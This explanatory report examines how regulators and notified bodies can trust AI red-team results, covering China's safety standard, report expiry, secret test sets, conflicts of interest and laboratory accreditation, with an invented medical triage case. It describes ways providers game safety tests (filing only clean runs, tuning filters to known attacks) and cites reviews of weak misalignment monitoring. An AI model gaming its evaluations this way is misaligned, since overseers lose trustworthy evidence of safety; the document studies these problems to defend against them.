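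The details first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003, from China's committee for cybersecurity standards. The current text is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination, breaches of privacy and seriously inaccurate medical information. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets these minimums:

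| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 judged by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

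Providers should update all three banks at least once a month. The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard, while the sizes, samples and monthly updates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The numbers are almost the same as in TC260-003, except that the older document specified three samples of 1,000: one judged by people, one by keywords and one by a classification model. The new text combines the two automated samples.

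The regime sets rules on several things that EU law currently leaves to each provider. It requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others, and it fixes the pass mark in advance. The bank of harmless questions is particularly useful because it catches a provider that passes the refusal test by making its model refuse nearly everything, and a triage assistant needs a similar check.

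But the pass mark covers all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 questions on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model that gave a harmful answer to all ten would lose only one percentage point.

The monthly update keeps the questions current only if providers make substantial changes. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of questions to change, so replacing a handful might be enough to comply. It requires a new in-house assessment after important model updates, but doesn't appear to require one when only the question bank changes. A provider could therefore update its bank this month without replacing last year's test result.

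The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions "to optimize the model" and then testing the model again. That can make the model safer, but if the provider uses the same questions for training and the final test, the result will mostly show how well the model learned them. The standard doesn't appear to require separate banks.

The largest gap is adaptive attacks, because the assessment method does not require testers to revise a question after the model refuses it. Providers must monitor what users type for injection and adversarial attacks, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that an institute under China's industry ministry began building a new benchmark in July. The institute said current frameworks fall short. The benchmark will combine automated stress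 testing with human oversight and cover jailbreaks, which could fill part of this gap.

In practice, the regulators test models themselves as well as relying on the provider's question bank. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes how companies give the authorities test accounts before release and may have to retrain a model several times until the authorities are satisfied. The authorities don't publish what they test, so their questions work as a held-back set. The questions probably become less secret with each round, though, because the company learns something about them from every rejection.

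The regulator has also asked for far more questions than the standard's minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from July 2024 that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. A larger question bank is harder to memorise, but it hasn't stopped companies preparing for the test. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), citing a later Wall Street Journal report, compares the work of agencies that help companies pass to coaching for a university entrance exam.

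Outsiders can rarely check whether the models do as well on unfamiliar questions. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

### How long a report stays valid

The AI Act doesn't appear to set an expiry date for test reports. An assessor who wants a report to expire has three main options.

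The simplest approach is to set a fixed period between tests. Payment-card scans, for example, are due at least every three months, and anyone can check the date. But the date is a poor guide to whether the attacks still matter. A new attack method may appear the day after the test, or nothing important may change for a year.

Alternatively, the report can expire when a specified event occurs, such as the discovery of a new class of attack. A change to the product is a separate reason to retest. This approach limits retesting to when it's needed, but the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new attack. A workable definition is a method that is missing from the tool's library and that someone has shown to work on a comparable product. Somebody also has to watch for new attacks, and a provider that would have to pay for a retest has little reason to do so. The tool vendor's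 release notes are a better trigger than the provider's judgement, because vendors want to advertise new attacks and the notes are dated.

The third option is continuous testing, in which the provider runs the tool every night or week with the latest library. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and that expert adversaries may get round them. The study recommends red-teaming and continuous monitoring after release. It concerns general-purpose models, but the argument applies equally to products built on them.

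Continuous testing can make false alarms likely, and it gives developers more opportunities to tune the product to the tool. If each weekly run has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit by bad luck, a sound product has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the runs are independent. The provider should repeat a failed run before acting on it, under a rule written down in advance.

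For a regulated product, it makes most sense to combine a maximum age for reports, an earlier expiry if a new class of attack appears, and frequent runs that give the provider early warning. The maximum age will be partly arbitrary, but a year looks too long given how quickly SWE-bench Pro stopped being useful, and a month would leave a notified body little time to read one report before the next arrived.

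### A fixed core and a secret part

New attacks make results harder to compare over time. Suppose attacks achieve 2% of goals in spring and 5% in autumn, but the provider replaced every goal in between. The product may have become weaker or the new goals may be easier to achieve, and nobody can tell which. Keeping the same goals avoids this problem, but the test gradually becomes less useful.

The usual compromise is to keep part of the test fixed and another part private and regularly updated. Vanschoren notes that AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from SWE-bench Verified and now favours tests that experts write privately.

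The fixed core shows whether old weaknesses have come back, and the secret part shows whether the product can handle attacks that its developers haven't prepared for. To keep the secret results comparable, the tester can run the old and new secret sets once on the same version of the product. If attacks achieve 2% of the old goals and 5% of the new ones, the new set is about 3 percentage points easier to attack, and the tester can allow for that when testing the next version. Each set needs a few hundred goals, because chance could easily produce a 3-point difference between small sets.

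Secret goals don't stay secret for long, because the provider's technical documentation has to include test logs and every message to a rented model passes through the supplier's servers. The contract can forbid the supplier from training on those messages, but the provider can still read them. The notified body should therefore use each secret set of goals for one decision and then add it to the fixed core. It also has to write new goals regularly, which will probably cost more than running them.

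Keeping some goals secret doesn't make the test adaptive, because the secret goals are still a fixed list. The tool should be free to revise its attacks on both the core and the secret goals.

### The triage report after seven months

In the invented triage case, the assessor first checks the tool's release notes, which show that the vendor has added several attack methods since May, two of which apply to a medical assistant. The provider reruns its 600 goals on version 3.1 with the December library. The attacker model achieves 24 goals, including nine that none of the four earlier runs had achieved. The fourth run with the old library had added only one new goal, so luck is unlikely to explain nine, and the attacks in the earlier reports were out of date.

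The provider then corrects all 38 known failures (the earlier 29 and the new nine) and releases version 3.2. The notified body has written 300 goals of its own, covering the same harms, and split them at random into two secret sets. It uses one set before the corrections and the other afterwards.

| Goals achieved (invented) | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's 600 known goals | 24 (4.0%) | 2 (0.3%) |
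| A new set of 150 secret goals | 7 (4.7%) | 6 (4.0%) |

On version 3.1, the known and secret goals were about equally hard to achieve. On version 3.2, the success rate for known goals has fallen almost to zero, while the rate for secret goals has hardly changed. The gap of 3.7 percentage points is larger than the combined margin of about 3.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The likely reason is that most of the corrections in the provider's logs are filter rules that match phrases from the 38 attacks.

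If the provider had submitted only the results for its own goals, version 3.2 would have looked more than ten times safer. The assessor asks the provider to fix the underlying weaknesses, for example by removing the assistant's permission to open other patients' records. The notified body then writes a third secret set for the next test.

The assessor also sets an expiry rule for the report that finally passes. The report will support the provider's claim for three months, or until the vendor adds a relevant attack method or someone reports a successful attack on the assistant, whichever comes first. Three months is a judgement, but a short period puts little burden on the provider because retests are cheap.

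The 12 successful attacks from the original May report go into the fixed core, and the provider replays them on every new version.

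## Check who ran the test and who paid for it

In the invented triage case, the provider removes the assistant's permission to open other patients' records and releases version 3.3. That largely settles the claim about leaked records. The provider also claims that users can get the assistant to play down an emergency on no more than 1% of attack goals, which is harder to support. It files a report in which the attacker model achieved none of 300 such goals, just enough to support the claim. But the provider also chose the tool, paid for it, ran it and decided which report to send, and any of these could have contributed to that result.

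None of this is improper. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, as saying that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An assessor who refused every report from an interested party would have almost nothing to read, because nearly everyone who tests AI systems has some stake in the result. It's more practical to work out in which direction each interest could bias the result and what evidence would reveal the bias.

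### Filing the best of several runs

A provider can mislead an assessor with accurate figures by running a test several times and reporting only a clean run, meaning one in which no attack succeeded. If attacks on a product really succeed on 1% of goals, a run of 300 goals has about a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of getting at least one clean run rises to about 26% with six runs and about 63% with 20. These figures assume that successes occur at random. If attacks on one goal succeed every time, no run will be clean. The 1% bound therefore holds only if the provider chose which run to report before seeing the results.

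Providers can also choose a tool that gives favorable results. A provider that ran all four tools from Zhou and colleagues' comparison but filed only the DeepTeam report would have left out a third of the scenarios that at least one tool broke. Providers can choose a lenient judge in the same way.

Much of this can happen without any intent to deceive. An engineer who sees a bad result looks for a mistake in the set-up, finds one and runs the test again. The same engineer is less likely to look for mistakes after a good result, so the faulty runs that remain in the report tend to be those that make the system look better.

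Annex IV of the AI Act requires all test reports, but an assessor can't ask for a report without knowing it exists. Two records can help the assessor find unreported runs. A provider that rents its model gets usage records from the supplier, and the number of requests indicates roughly how many runs took place. The provider can also keep a register and tell the notified body about each run before starting it, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A provider could keep runs out of both records by using an undisclosed account, so the assessor should ask for a list of every account that could access the test copy.

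### Who owns the tool

Of the four tools that Zhou and colleagues compared, Microsoft develops PyRIT, Confident AI develops DeepTeam and Dreadnode sells its own. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company behind the fourth, Promptfoo, and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, confirmed the agreement in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* and said that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies rely on the tool. According to both announcements, the sale was still subject to the usual closing conditions. Because ownership can change, a red-team report should name the tool's owner on the day of the test.

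Once the sale closes, OpenAI will own a tool that people use to test its models and its rivals' models. It would gain if the tool found fewer faults in its own models or more in its rivals', though ownership isn't evidence that either has happened. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting other companies' models and to keep the tool open source, so outsiders can read the code and compare versions. That protection is weaker for the testing inside Frontier, which may diverge from the open version. OpenAI also plans integrated reporting to help customers meet compliance expectations. A company that builds on Frontier could then get its model, platform, red-team test and compliance records from one supplier.

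An assessor who suspects that a tool favours its owner's model can have an engineer plant the same weaknesses in two copies of a product, one running on the owner's model and one on a rival's. Suppose the engineer plants 20 in each. The owner's tool finds 9 in the first copy and 15 in the second, while an unconnected tool finds 14 and 15 (all figures invented). The weaknesses seem about equally easy to find in both copies, so the model itself probably doesn't explain why the owner's tool found six fewer in the first. Chance still might, with only 20 weaknesses, so it would be unfair to accuse anyone before repeating the test with more.

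A vendor that sells both attacks and defences has a different conflict. It profits from an alarming result before the customer buys its filter and from a reassuring one afterwards. Even if the vendor is honest, its engineers may have tuned the filter on the same attack library that the tool uses, so the tool would send mainly attacks that the filter already blocks. In the triage case, the assessor learns from an invoice that version 3.3 has a new filter from the vendor of the red-teaming tool. A run with another company's tool would show how much of the improvement depends on the filter and the original tool sharing attacks.

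### One model family in three roles

Testers often use one company's models as the target, attacker and judge because they already have an account with that company. Zhou and colleagues used GPT models to attack applications that mostly ran on a GPT model.

When the attacker, target and judge models come from the same family, gaps in knowledge that they share are a bigger problem than who paid for the test. Suppose the family has learned to treat jaw pain as a dental problem, although it can be a sign of a heart attack. The target gives the wrong advice, the judge misses the error, and the attacker never uses jaw pain to try to make the target fail. Together, these errors make the report look cleaner than it should. Rescoring the stored responses with another company's judge model costs little, and a clinician can read the ones on which the judges disagree. Different judges have sometimes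 been almost unanimous and wrong, so the clinician should also read some responses on which they agree.

The same caution applies when a developer uses its model to review a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of risks from misaligned models, most of which are Claude models. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't replace an outside review.

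### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The notified body also has a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses it and pays its fees. Some of the best evidence on this arrangement comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They report the trial, which involved factories in the state, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

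Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the trial hired and paid private firms to do this. The scheme had safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

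The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly moved half the plants in each region to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced.
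- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the same agencies also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare them with the auditors' reports. Of the audits under that system, 29% falsely reported a reading as within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues say that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% actually were.

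The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Average emissions from plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far over the limit.

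### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, although other evidence suggests the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The regulator's help may have mattered too. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes under study and had people on the study team.

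Notified bodies work under closer supervision than Gujarat's auditors did, so Gujarat's 29% rate shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. The Medical Device Regulation forbids them to tie assessors' pay to the results, and it forbids a manufacturer to apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. But Gujarat had rules on paper too, and BRE's client-funded fire test for Celotex went wrong in a country with long experience of product testing. The lesson that transfers best is that somebody has to check the auditor's work against an independent measurement.

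Red-team results are harder to back-check than smoke measurements. Two honest teams can get different attack success rates on the same product, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. Even when the results match, the test may have been poor, because a report can be accurate about weak attacks. Back-checkers therefore need to run some attacks of their own.

Random assignment and central payment would need a change in the law, since the Medical Device Regulation lets manufacturers choose their notified body, but unannounced back-checks wouldn't. A notified body could choose a laboratory, pay the laboratory a flat fee from the charges to the provider, and have it check a random fifth of all red-team reports. The triage provider has to submit a new report every three months, so it would have a 59% chance of at least one back-check a year. A body that handles many products could also look for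 an improbably large number of results just inside the limit, the pattern seen in Gujarat.

### Laboratories that a manufacturer owns

US law on children's products offers a compromise for companies that want to do their own testing. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires third-party testing of children's products that fall under federal safety rules, by laboratories that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. A manufacturer may nevertheless own the laboratory. The CPSC calls such a laboratory "firewalled" and must first find, by formal order, that accepting it would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory also needs procedures to ensure that:

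- the manufacturer and other interested parties can't exert undue influence on its test results
- the CPSC hears immediately of any attempt to hide results or exert such influence
- anyone can report undue influence to the CPSC in confidence.

The CPSC's rules apply these conditions when a manufacturer owns at least 10% of a laboratory that tests its products, or controls the laboratory in another way, such as by appointing most of its board. The laboratory must submit charts showing who reports to whom and records of yearly staff training on how to report undue influence. It also needs the same technical accreditation as any other laboratory.

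An AI provider could copy most of this for its internal red team. The team would report to the board instead of the head of product, nobody's bonus would depend on a release date, and testers could contact the notified body in confidence. This would improve on the usual arrangement, in which the engineers who built the filters may also decide whether an attack on them counts.

A firewall keeps managers from pressuring testers, but it doesn't stop testers from choosing easy goals on their own. This matters less in toy testing, because a laboratory measuring lead in paint follows a set method and compares the result with a legal limit. A red team chooses its goals, tool, judge and stopping point, so somebody outside the company should approve those choices before the run.

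### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The European Commission's AI Office is working on a way to grade how independent outside testers are. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the requirements would apply when developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which have separate duties under Article 55, hire outside evaluators. They don't cover laboratories that test a product like the triage assistant, but they are the closest thing the EU has to an official view on what makes a red-teamer independent.

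The AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July and published a report on the workshop on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system with criteria for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the field where the risk arises, have the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

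These three kinds of influence are worth considering separately. An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer may still depend on the developer's engineers to run every test, which gives the developer operational influence. Another evaluator may run its own tests but earn most of its income from the developer.

The experts' feedback was mostly positive, but they also raised concerns and asked for clarifications. Some of their suggestions were about how to score financial and management independence, which is hard to do. A subsidiary clearly isn't independent, but it's harder to decide how many points an evaluator should lose if one developer provides 30% of its income. Also, if the scores for the two sets of criteria are added together, a brilliant evaluator could make up for being financially dependent. A minimum score on each set would avoid this. The AI Office says its views may change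 as the field develops.

Some evaluators want firmer limits. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside leading AI companies with employee-like access. It proposes that those companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, that payment should not depend on the findings, and that evaluators should keep their funding even if the findings are unflattering. Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain from demand for such work, but the conditions would also cost some of them business.

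The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, asks whether individual evaluators should rotate and observe cooling-off periods, and who could grade them. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation achieves little by itself if the next auditor also needs to please the client.

### What METR learned from unpublished material

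METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. The reports are broad safety assessments, not red-team reports, but METR's reviews show what an outsider can add with access to material the public can't read.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. This difference matters because a conclusion based on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

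After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert could not have learned this from the public report. The equivalent in a conformity assessment is a notified body that reads the logs of all eight runs when the provider's summary covers only one.

The terms of the review were poor because Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions, and that they changed only minor wording and some methodological details in response to its comments, not their conclusions. But even if every published review carried a statement like this, readers would never see the reviews a company had blocked, just as they don't see the other runs when a company files only the best one.

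Two weeks later, METR published another review on better terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had followed another useful practice in an earlier review, in May. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report, so it published both an original and an updated version of the review, with an appendix on the differences.

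SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

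In its October review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, whereas a notified body can demand more evidence and refuse a certificate. A notified body that doesn't use those powers gives up its main advantage over a voluntary reviewer.

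### The case for letting providers test themselves

Providers know things about their products that outsiders take weeks to learn. The triage provider's engineers know which filter they loosened after complaints, which symptoms confuse the model and which temporary database permissions nobody removed. They can also run attacks every night, while an outside laboratory might come twice a year. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, accept that internal assessments can offer such insights, but argue that organisational bias and commercial priorities often constrain these assessments.

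Strict independence could also leave too few testers. A rule against any other significant business with the provider would exclude many security firms, because they often sell advice and software as well as tests. Public bodies can't easily make up the shortage. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the EU unit that evaluates the most powerful general-purpose models had 36 staff. Far more products will need conformity assessment than there are models of that kind. Tlaie and Farrell call the shortage a valid concern, but reply that delay would entrench poor practices that are harder to reform later. They suggest starting with high-stakes applications and the most advanced models.

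Both sides have a point, because only some of the tasks in a test need an outsider. The provider can set up the test copy, run the tool and investigate the failures. Outsiders who are independent of the provider should write some of the goals, see the full list of runs, check a sample of the judge's verdicts and do occasional back-checks. For a product like the triage assistant, their part might take one or two weeks instead of several months. This arrangement would also make good use of the provider's knowledge if its engineers have to tell the outsiders where they think the product is weak.

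### What a report should disclose

UK AISI advises evaluators to describe each evaluation separately, including how they tried to draw out the system's capabilities. For conformity assessment, the report should also disclose the interests of everyone involved and any runs that reflect badly on the provider.

| Disclosure | How the assessor can check it |
|---|---|
| Every run on this version, with its date, purpose and result, including abandoned runs and runs with other tools | Compare the list with the supplier's usage records and the register of runs |
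| Who chose the goals, tool, judge and pass mark, and whom they report to | Ask for an organisation chart and interview one of the testers alone |
| Who owned the tool on the day of the test, and what else that company supplies for the product | Read the invoices and the vendor's announcements |
| Which companies' models served as target, attacker and judge | Check the model identifiers in the logs |
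| Who paid the testers, whether any payment depended on the result, and what other business they do with the provider | Read the contract |
| What access the testers asked for and didn't get | Ask the testers |
| Who could change, delay or block the report, and whether anyone did | Compare the final report with the testers' last draft |
| Earlier applications that the provider withdrew or another notified body refused | Medical-device manufacturers must already declare these |

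Disclosure does little good if nobody acts on it. People in Gujarat knew that the plants paid their auditors, but this didn't make the readings more accurate. Each answer about who ran or paid for a test should therefore lead to a specific check, such as repeating the test with a second tool if the first tool's vendor also supplied the filter.

In the triage case, the first line of the table matters most. A run of 300 goals with five attempts at each makes 1,500 attempts, but the supplier recorded about 12,000 for version 3.3, enough for eight runs. The provider filed one run, and its engineers say they regarded the other seven as trials. They hand over the logs. Two of the seven runs had crashed. Across the other five, the attacker model got the assistant to play down an emergency on three different goals, and a nurse confirms all three.

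The provider can no longer claim a clean result, because the system failed on three of the 300 goals. That is exactly 1%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about 2.9%. The assessor asks the provider to correct the three failures and register its next run in advance. That run will use a tool from a vendor that supplies nothing else in the product, and the notified body will write a third of the goals.

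## Choose a route for accepting tests the assessor did not run

In the invented triage case, the provider corrects the three failures, releases version 3.4 and registers a new run of 300 goals about playing down emergencies. The notified body must now decide how closely to supervise that run. It could read the finished report, send someone to watch, repeat some of the attacks or hire its own red team. Product certifiers have faced this choice for decades, and their standards include rules for part of it.

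### When a certifier may use someone else's test

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products. EA, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, prefers it for notified bodies working under Annex VII of the AI Act, because these notified bodies examine technical documentation as well as auditing the provider's quality system (EA, 2026). National accreditation bodies have had to follow EA's preferences since April 2023, unless the authority that designates notified bodies publishes a different choice, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that the preferences are not law.

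Medical devices are an exception. Authorities designate notified bodies for them without using accreditation, so the triage provider's notified body doesn't need to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065. But EA also considers that standard the best fit for the main medical-device procedures, so it's a reasonable benchmark for the triage case.

Under clause 6.2 of the standard, a certifier that tests products itself must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. If it outsources the tests, the laboratory must meet those requirements, and the certifier remains responsible for the work. The laboratory may belong to the client, as long as the certifier manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence.

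Clause 7.4.5 covers tests completed before the client applied. The certifier may rely on them only if it takes responsibility for the results. It must also satisfy itself that the laboratory meets the conditions for outsourced work, plus any set by the certification scheme, which is the set of rules for certifying a particular kind of product. A certifier can therefore use a red-team report that predates the application, but it can't shift responsibility for errors in the report to the laboratory.

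ANAB, a US accreditation body, explains that clause 7.4.5 applies only where the scheme makes evaluation the certifier's job. Some schemes expect the client to arrange the evaluation before applying. EA's *Legally binding contracts* (2019) cites an earlier decision that a certifier can qualify for accreditation even if it does no evaluation and only reviews the results and decides on certification.

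The AI Act doesn't clearly match either arrangement. The provider has to test its system before sale, so a notified body could treat the red-team report as another document to examine and not apply clause 7.4.5. But the notified body must run tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If it decides not to test because it has the report, the report replaces the body's own test, and applying clause 7.4.5 seems sensible. A certification scheme for AI could settle whether the clause applies. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft revision of the guidance on writing schemes, has a clause on prior conformity assessment results.

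Accreditation for Annex VII may also reveal little about a body's ability to test. EA treats the annex as equivalent to module H1, one of the EU's standard assessment procedures. According to iTeh Standards, the notified body reviews only the documentation and the quality assurance under H1. EA (2020) set out extra requirements that accreditors should check for each module. Those for H1 cover auditing quality systems, while those for examining a product type cover testing. EA's list from May 2026 specifies "testing and inspection capability" for type examination under the Cyber Resilience Act, but its entry for the AI Act has no such note.

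Clause 6.2 still applies whenever the body tests something. But an accreditor could approve a body for Annex VII mainly because it audits well, so a provider should ask whether anyone has examined the body's testing. In June 2026 EA published a revised edition of the rules with a new chapter on subcontracting, and gave accreditors a year to put it into practice.

### What a red-team laboratory has to show

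A laboratory that uses an automated red-teaming tool has no published standard method to follow, so ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to validate its own method. It can do this by measuring something with a known value (such as a set of planted weaknesses), varying the conditions (such as the attacker model), or comparing its results with those of another method or laboratory.

Keeping the validation current is harder. The laboratory must revalidate the method if a change affects the original validation, and a new attack library or attacker model could easily do so. A laboratory that updates its tool every month would need a quick check, such as an overnight run against a copy with planted weaknesses. It would also need a flexible scope of accreditation, which would let it change its methods within agreed limits without asking the accreditor each time.

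The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results. A confidence interval for the attack success rate covers only part of this uncertainty, because it doesn't show how much better a different attacker would have done. Where a method rules out a rigorous calculation, the standard allows an estimate based on theory or experience. A laboratory could therefore report both the interval and the share of planted weaknesses that its tool found.

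If the laboratory also states that the product meets a limit, it must document its decision rule, which specifies how uncertainty affects the verdict. The triage provider's risk file already contains such a rule, which is to compare the upper end of the interval with the limit.

A laboratory has to keep measurements separate from opinions, such as the judgment "safe" in the first triage report. Accreditation can also cover opinions. EA (2026) lists a document on assessing them among its publications from the first half of the year.

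Automated red teaming can do very well on data control. The standard requires a laboratory to protect its data from tampering and loss, check its calculations, and validate the software that manages its data. A red-teaming tool can timestamp and store every message, which is a fuller record than most physical tests leave. Under one note in the standard, commercial software in general use counts as sufficiently validated if the laboratory uses it as its makers intended. The laboratory should still validate a red-teaming tool as a test method, even if a vendor cites this note, because the tool selects the attacks and often evaluates the results.

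If another company holds the laboratory's data, as happens with hosted tools and models, the laboratory must ensure that the company meets the same requirements. A small laboratory is unlikely to persuade a large model supplier to change its standard terms, so it may have to keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives.

Under the standard, a laboratory must identify risks to its impartiality and remove or minimise them, but it can belong to the manufacturer whose products it tests. EA's 2020 rules call these criteria "insufficient" to establish the independence that EU law requires of notified bodies. A provider's internal red team could in principle obtain accreditation, so an assessor who receives an accredited report still has to find out who owns the laboratory and who paid for the test.

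### How electrical certifiers supervise manufacturers' laboratories

Makers of electrical goods often test products in their own laboratories because they already have the equipment and engineers. The IECEE, a certification system run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, allows this at four levels of supervision. Certifiers in more than 50 countries take part and recognise one another's test results.

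| IECEE stage | Who runs the tests | What the outside body does | Equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outside body's staff, on the manufacturer's premises | Runs the tests with the manufacturer's equipment | The notified body's engineers operate the tool on the provider's test copy |
| 2 | The manufacturer's staff | Witnesses the tests | An assessor attends every run that the provider wants to file |
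| 3 | The manufacturer's staff | Witnesses some tests and supervises the rest less closely | An assessor attends some runs and reviews the logs of the others |
| 4 | The manufacturer's staff | Relies mainly on periodic checks of the laboratory | An assessor inspects the red team periodically and reads its reports |

An AI provider could start at stage 2 and move to stage 3 after, say, four witnessed runs without a discrepancy. If the notified body later found an undisclosed run, the provider would go back to stage 2. This would reward honest reporting and give the assessor more time for providers with a worse record or none.

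Witnessing is more informative for electrical goods than for automated red-teaming, because electrical tests follow detailed published standards. A witness can see whether an engineer put the temperature sensor in the right place and whether the reading exceeded the limit. Someone watching a red-teaming tool sees messages scroll past and cannot tell from them whether the goals were well chosen. The witness therefore has to approve the goals, the judge and the settings beforehand, and the run itself may be the least important part to watch.

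### Summary reports and fabricated data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses accreditation to reduce how much its reviewers have to read. It launched its Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) as a pilot in 2020 and later made it permanent. FDA-recognised accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and additional FDA specifications. The scheme covers basic safety tests of electrical medical equipment and tests of whether a device's materials harm the body.

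A manufacturer that uses an ASCA laboratory submits a declaration of conformity and a summary of the test. The FDA generally doesn't ask for the full report, although it can if it has a reason. It still decides whether the device may go on sale.

This works because the tests follow standards that the FDA already recognises. If a summary names the standard and reports a pass, the reviewer knows roughly what the laboratory did. The reviewer can't learn this from a summary of a red-team run, because the result depends on the goals, attacker model and judge that the laboratory chose. Until there is a recognised red-teaming method, a notified body should ask for the full logs, even from an accredited laboratory.

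In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers about an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories, some of it fabricated or copied from tests of other devices. It told manufacturers to vet laboratories before hiring them and to verify the results before submitting them. In May 2025 it announced that it would reject all study data from two Chinese laboratories until they addressed its concerns about data integrity.

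Copied data is much easier to notice in a full report than in a summary, because the full report shows the readings and two devices rarely produce exactly the same ones. A regulator that reads only summaries depends on the accreditor to notice copying, and an accreditor sees only a sample of a laboratory's work on occasional visits.

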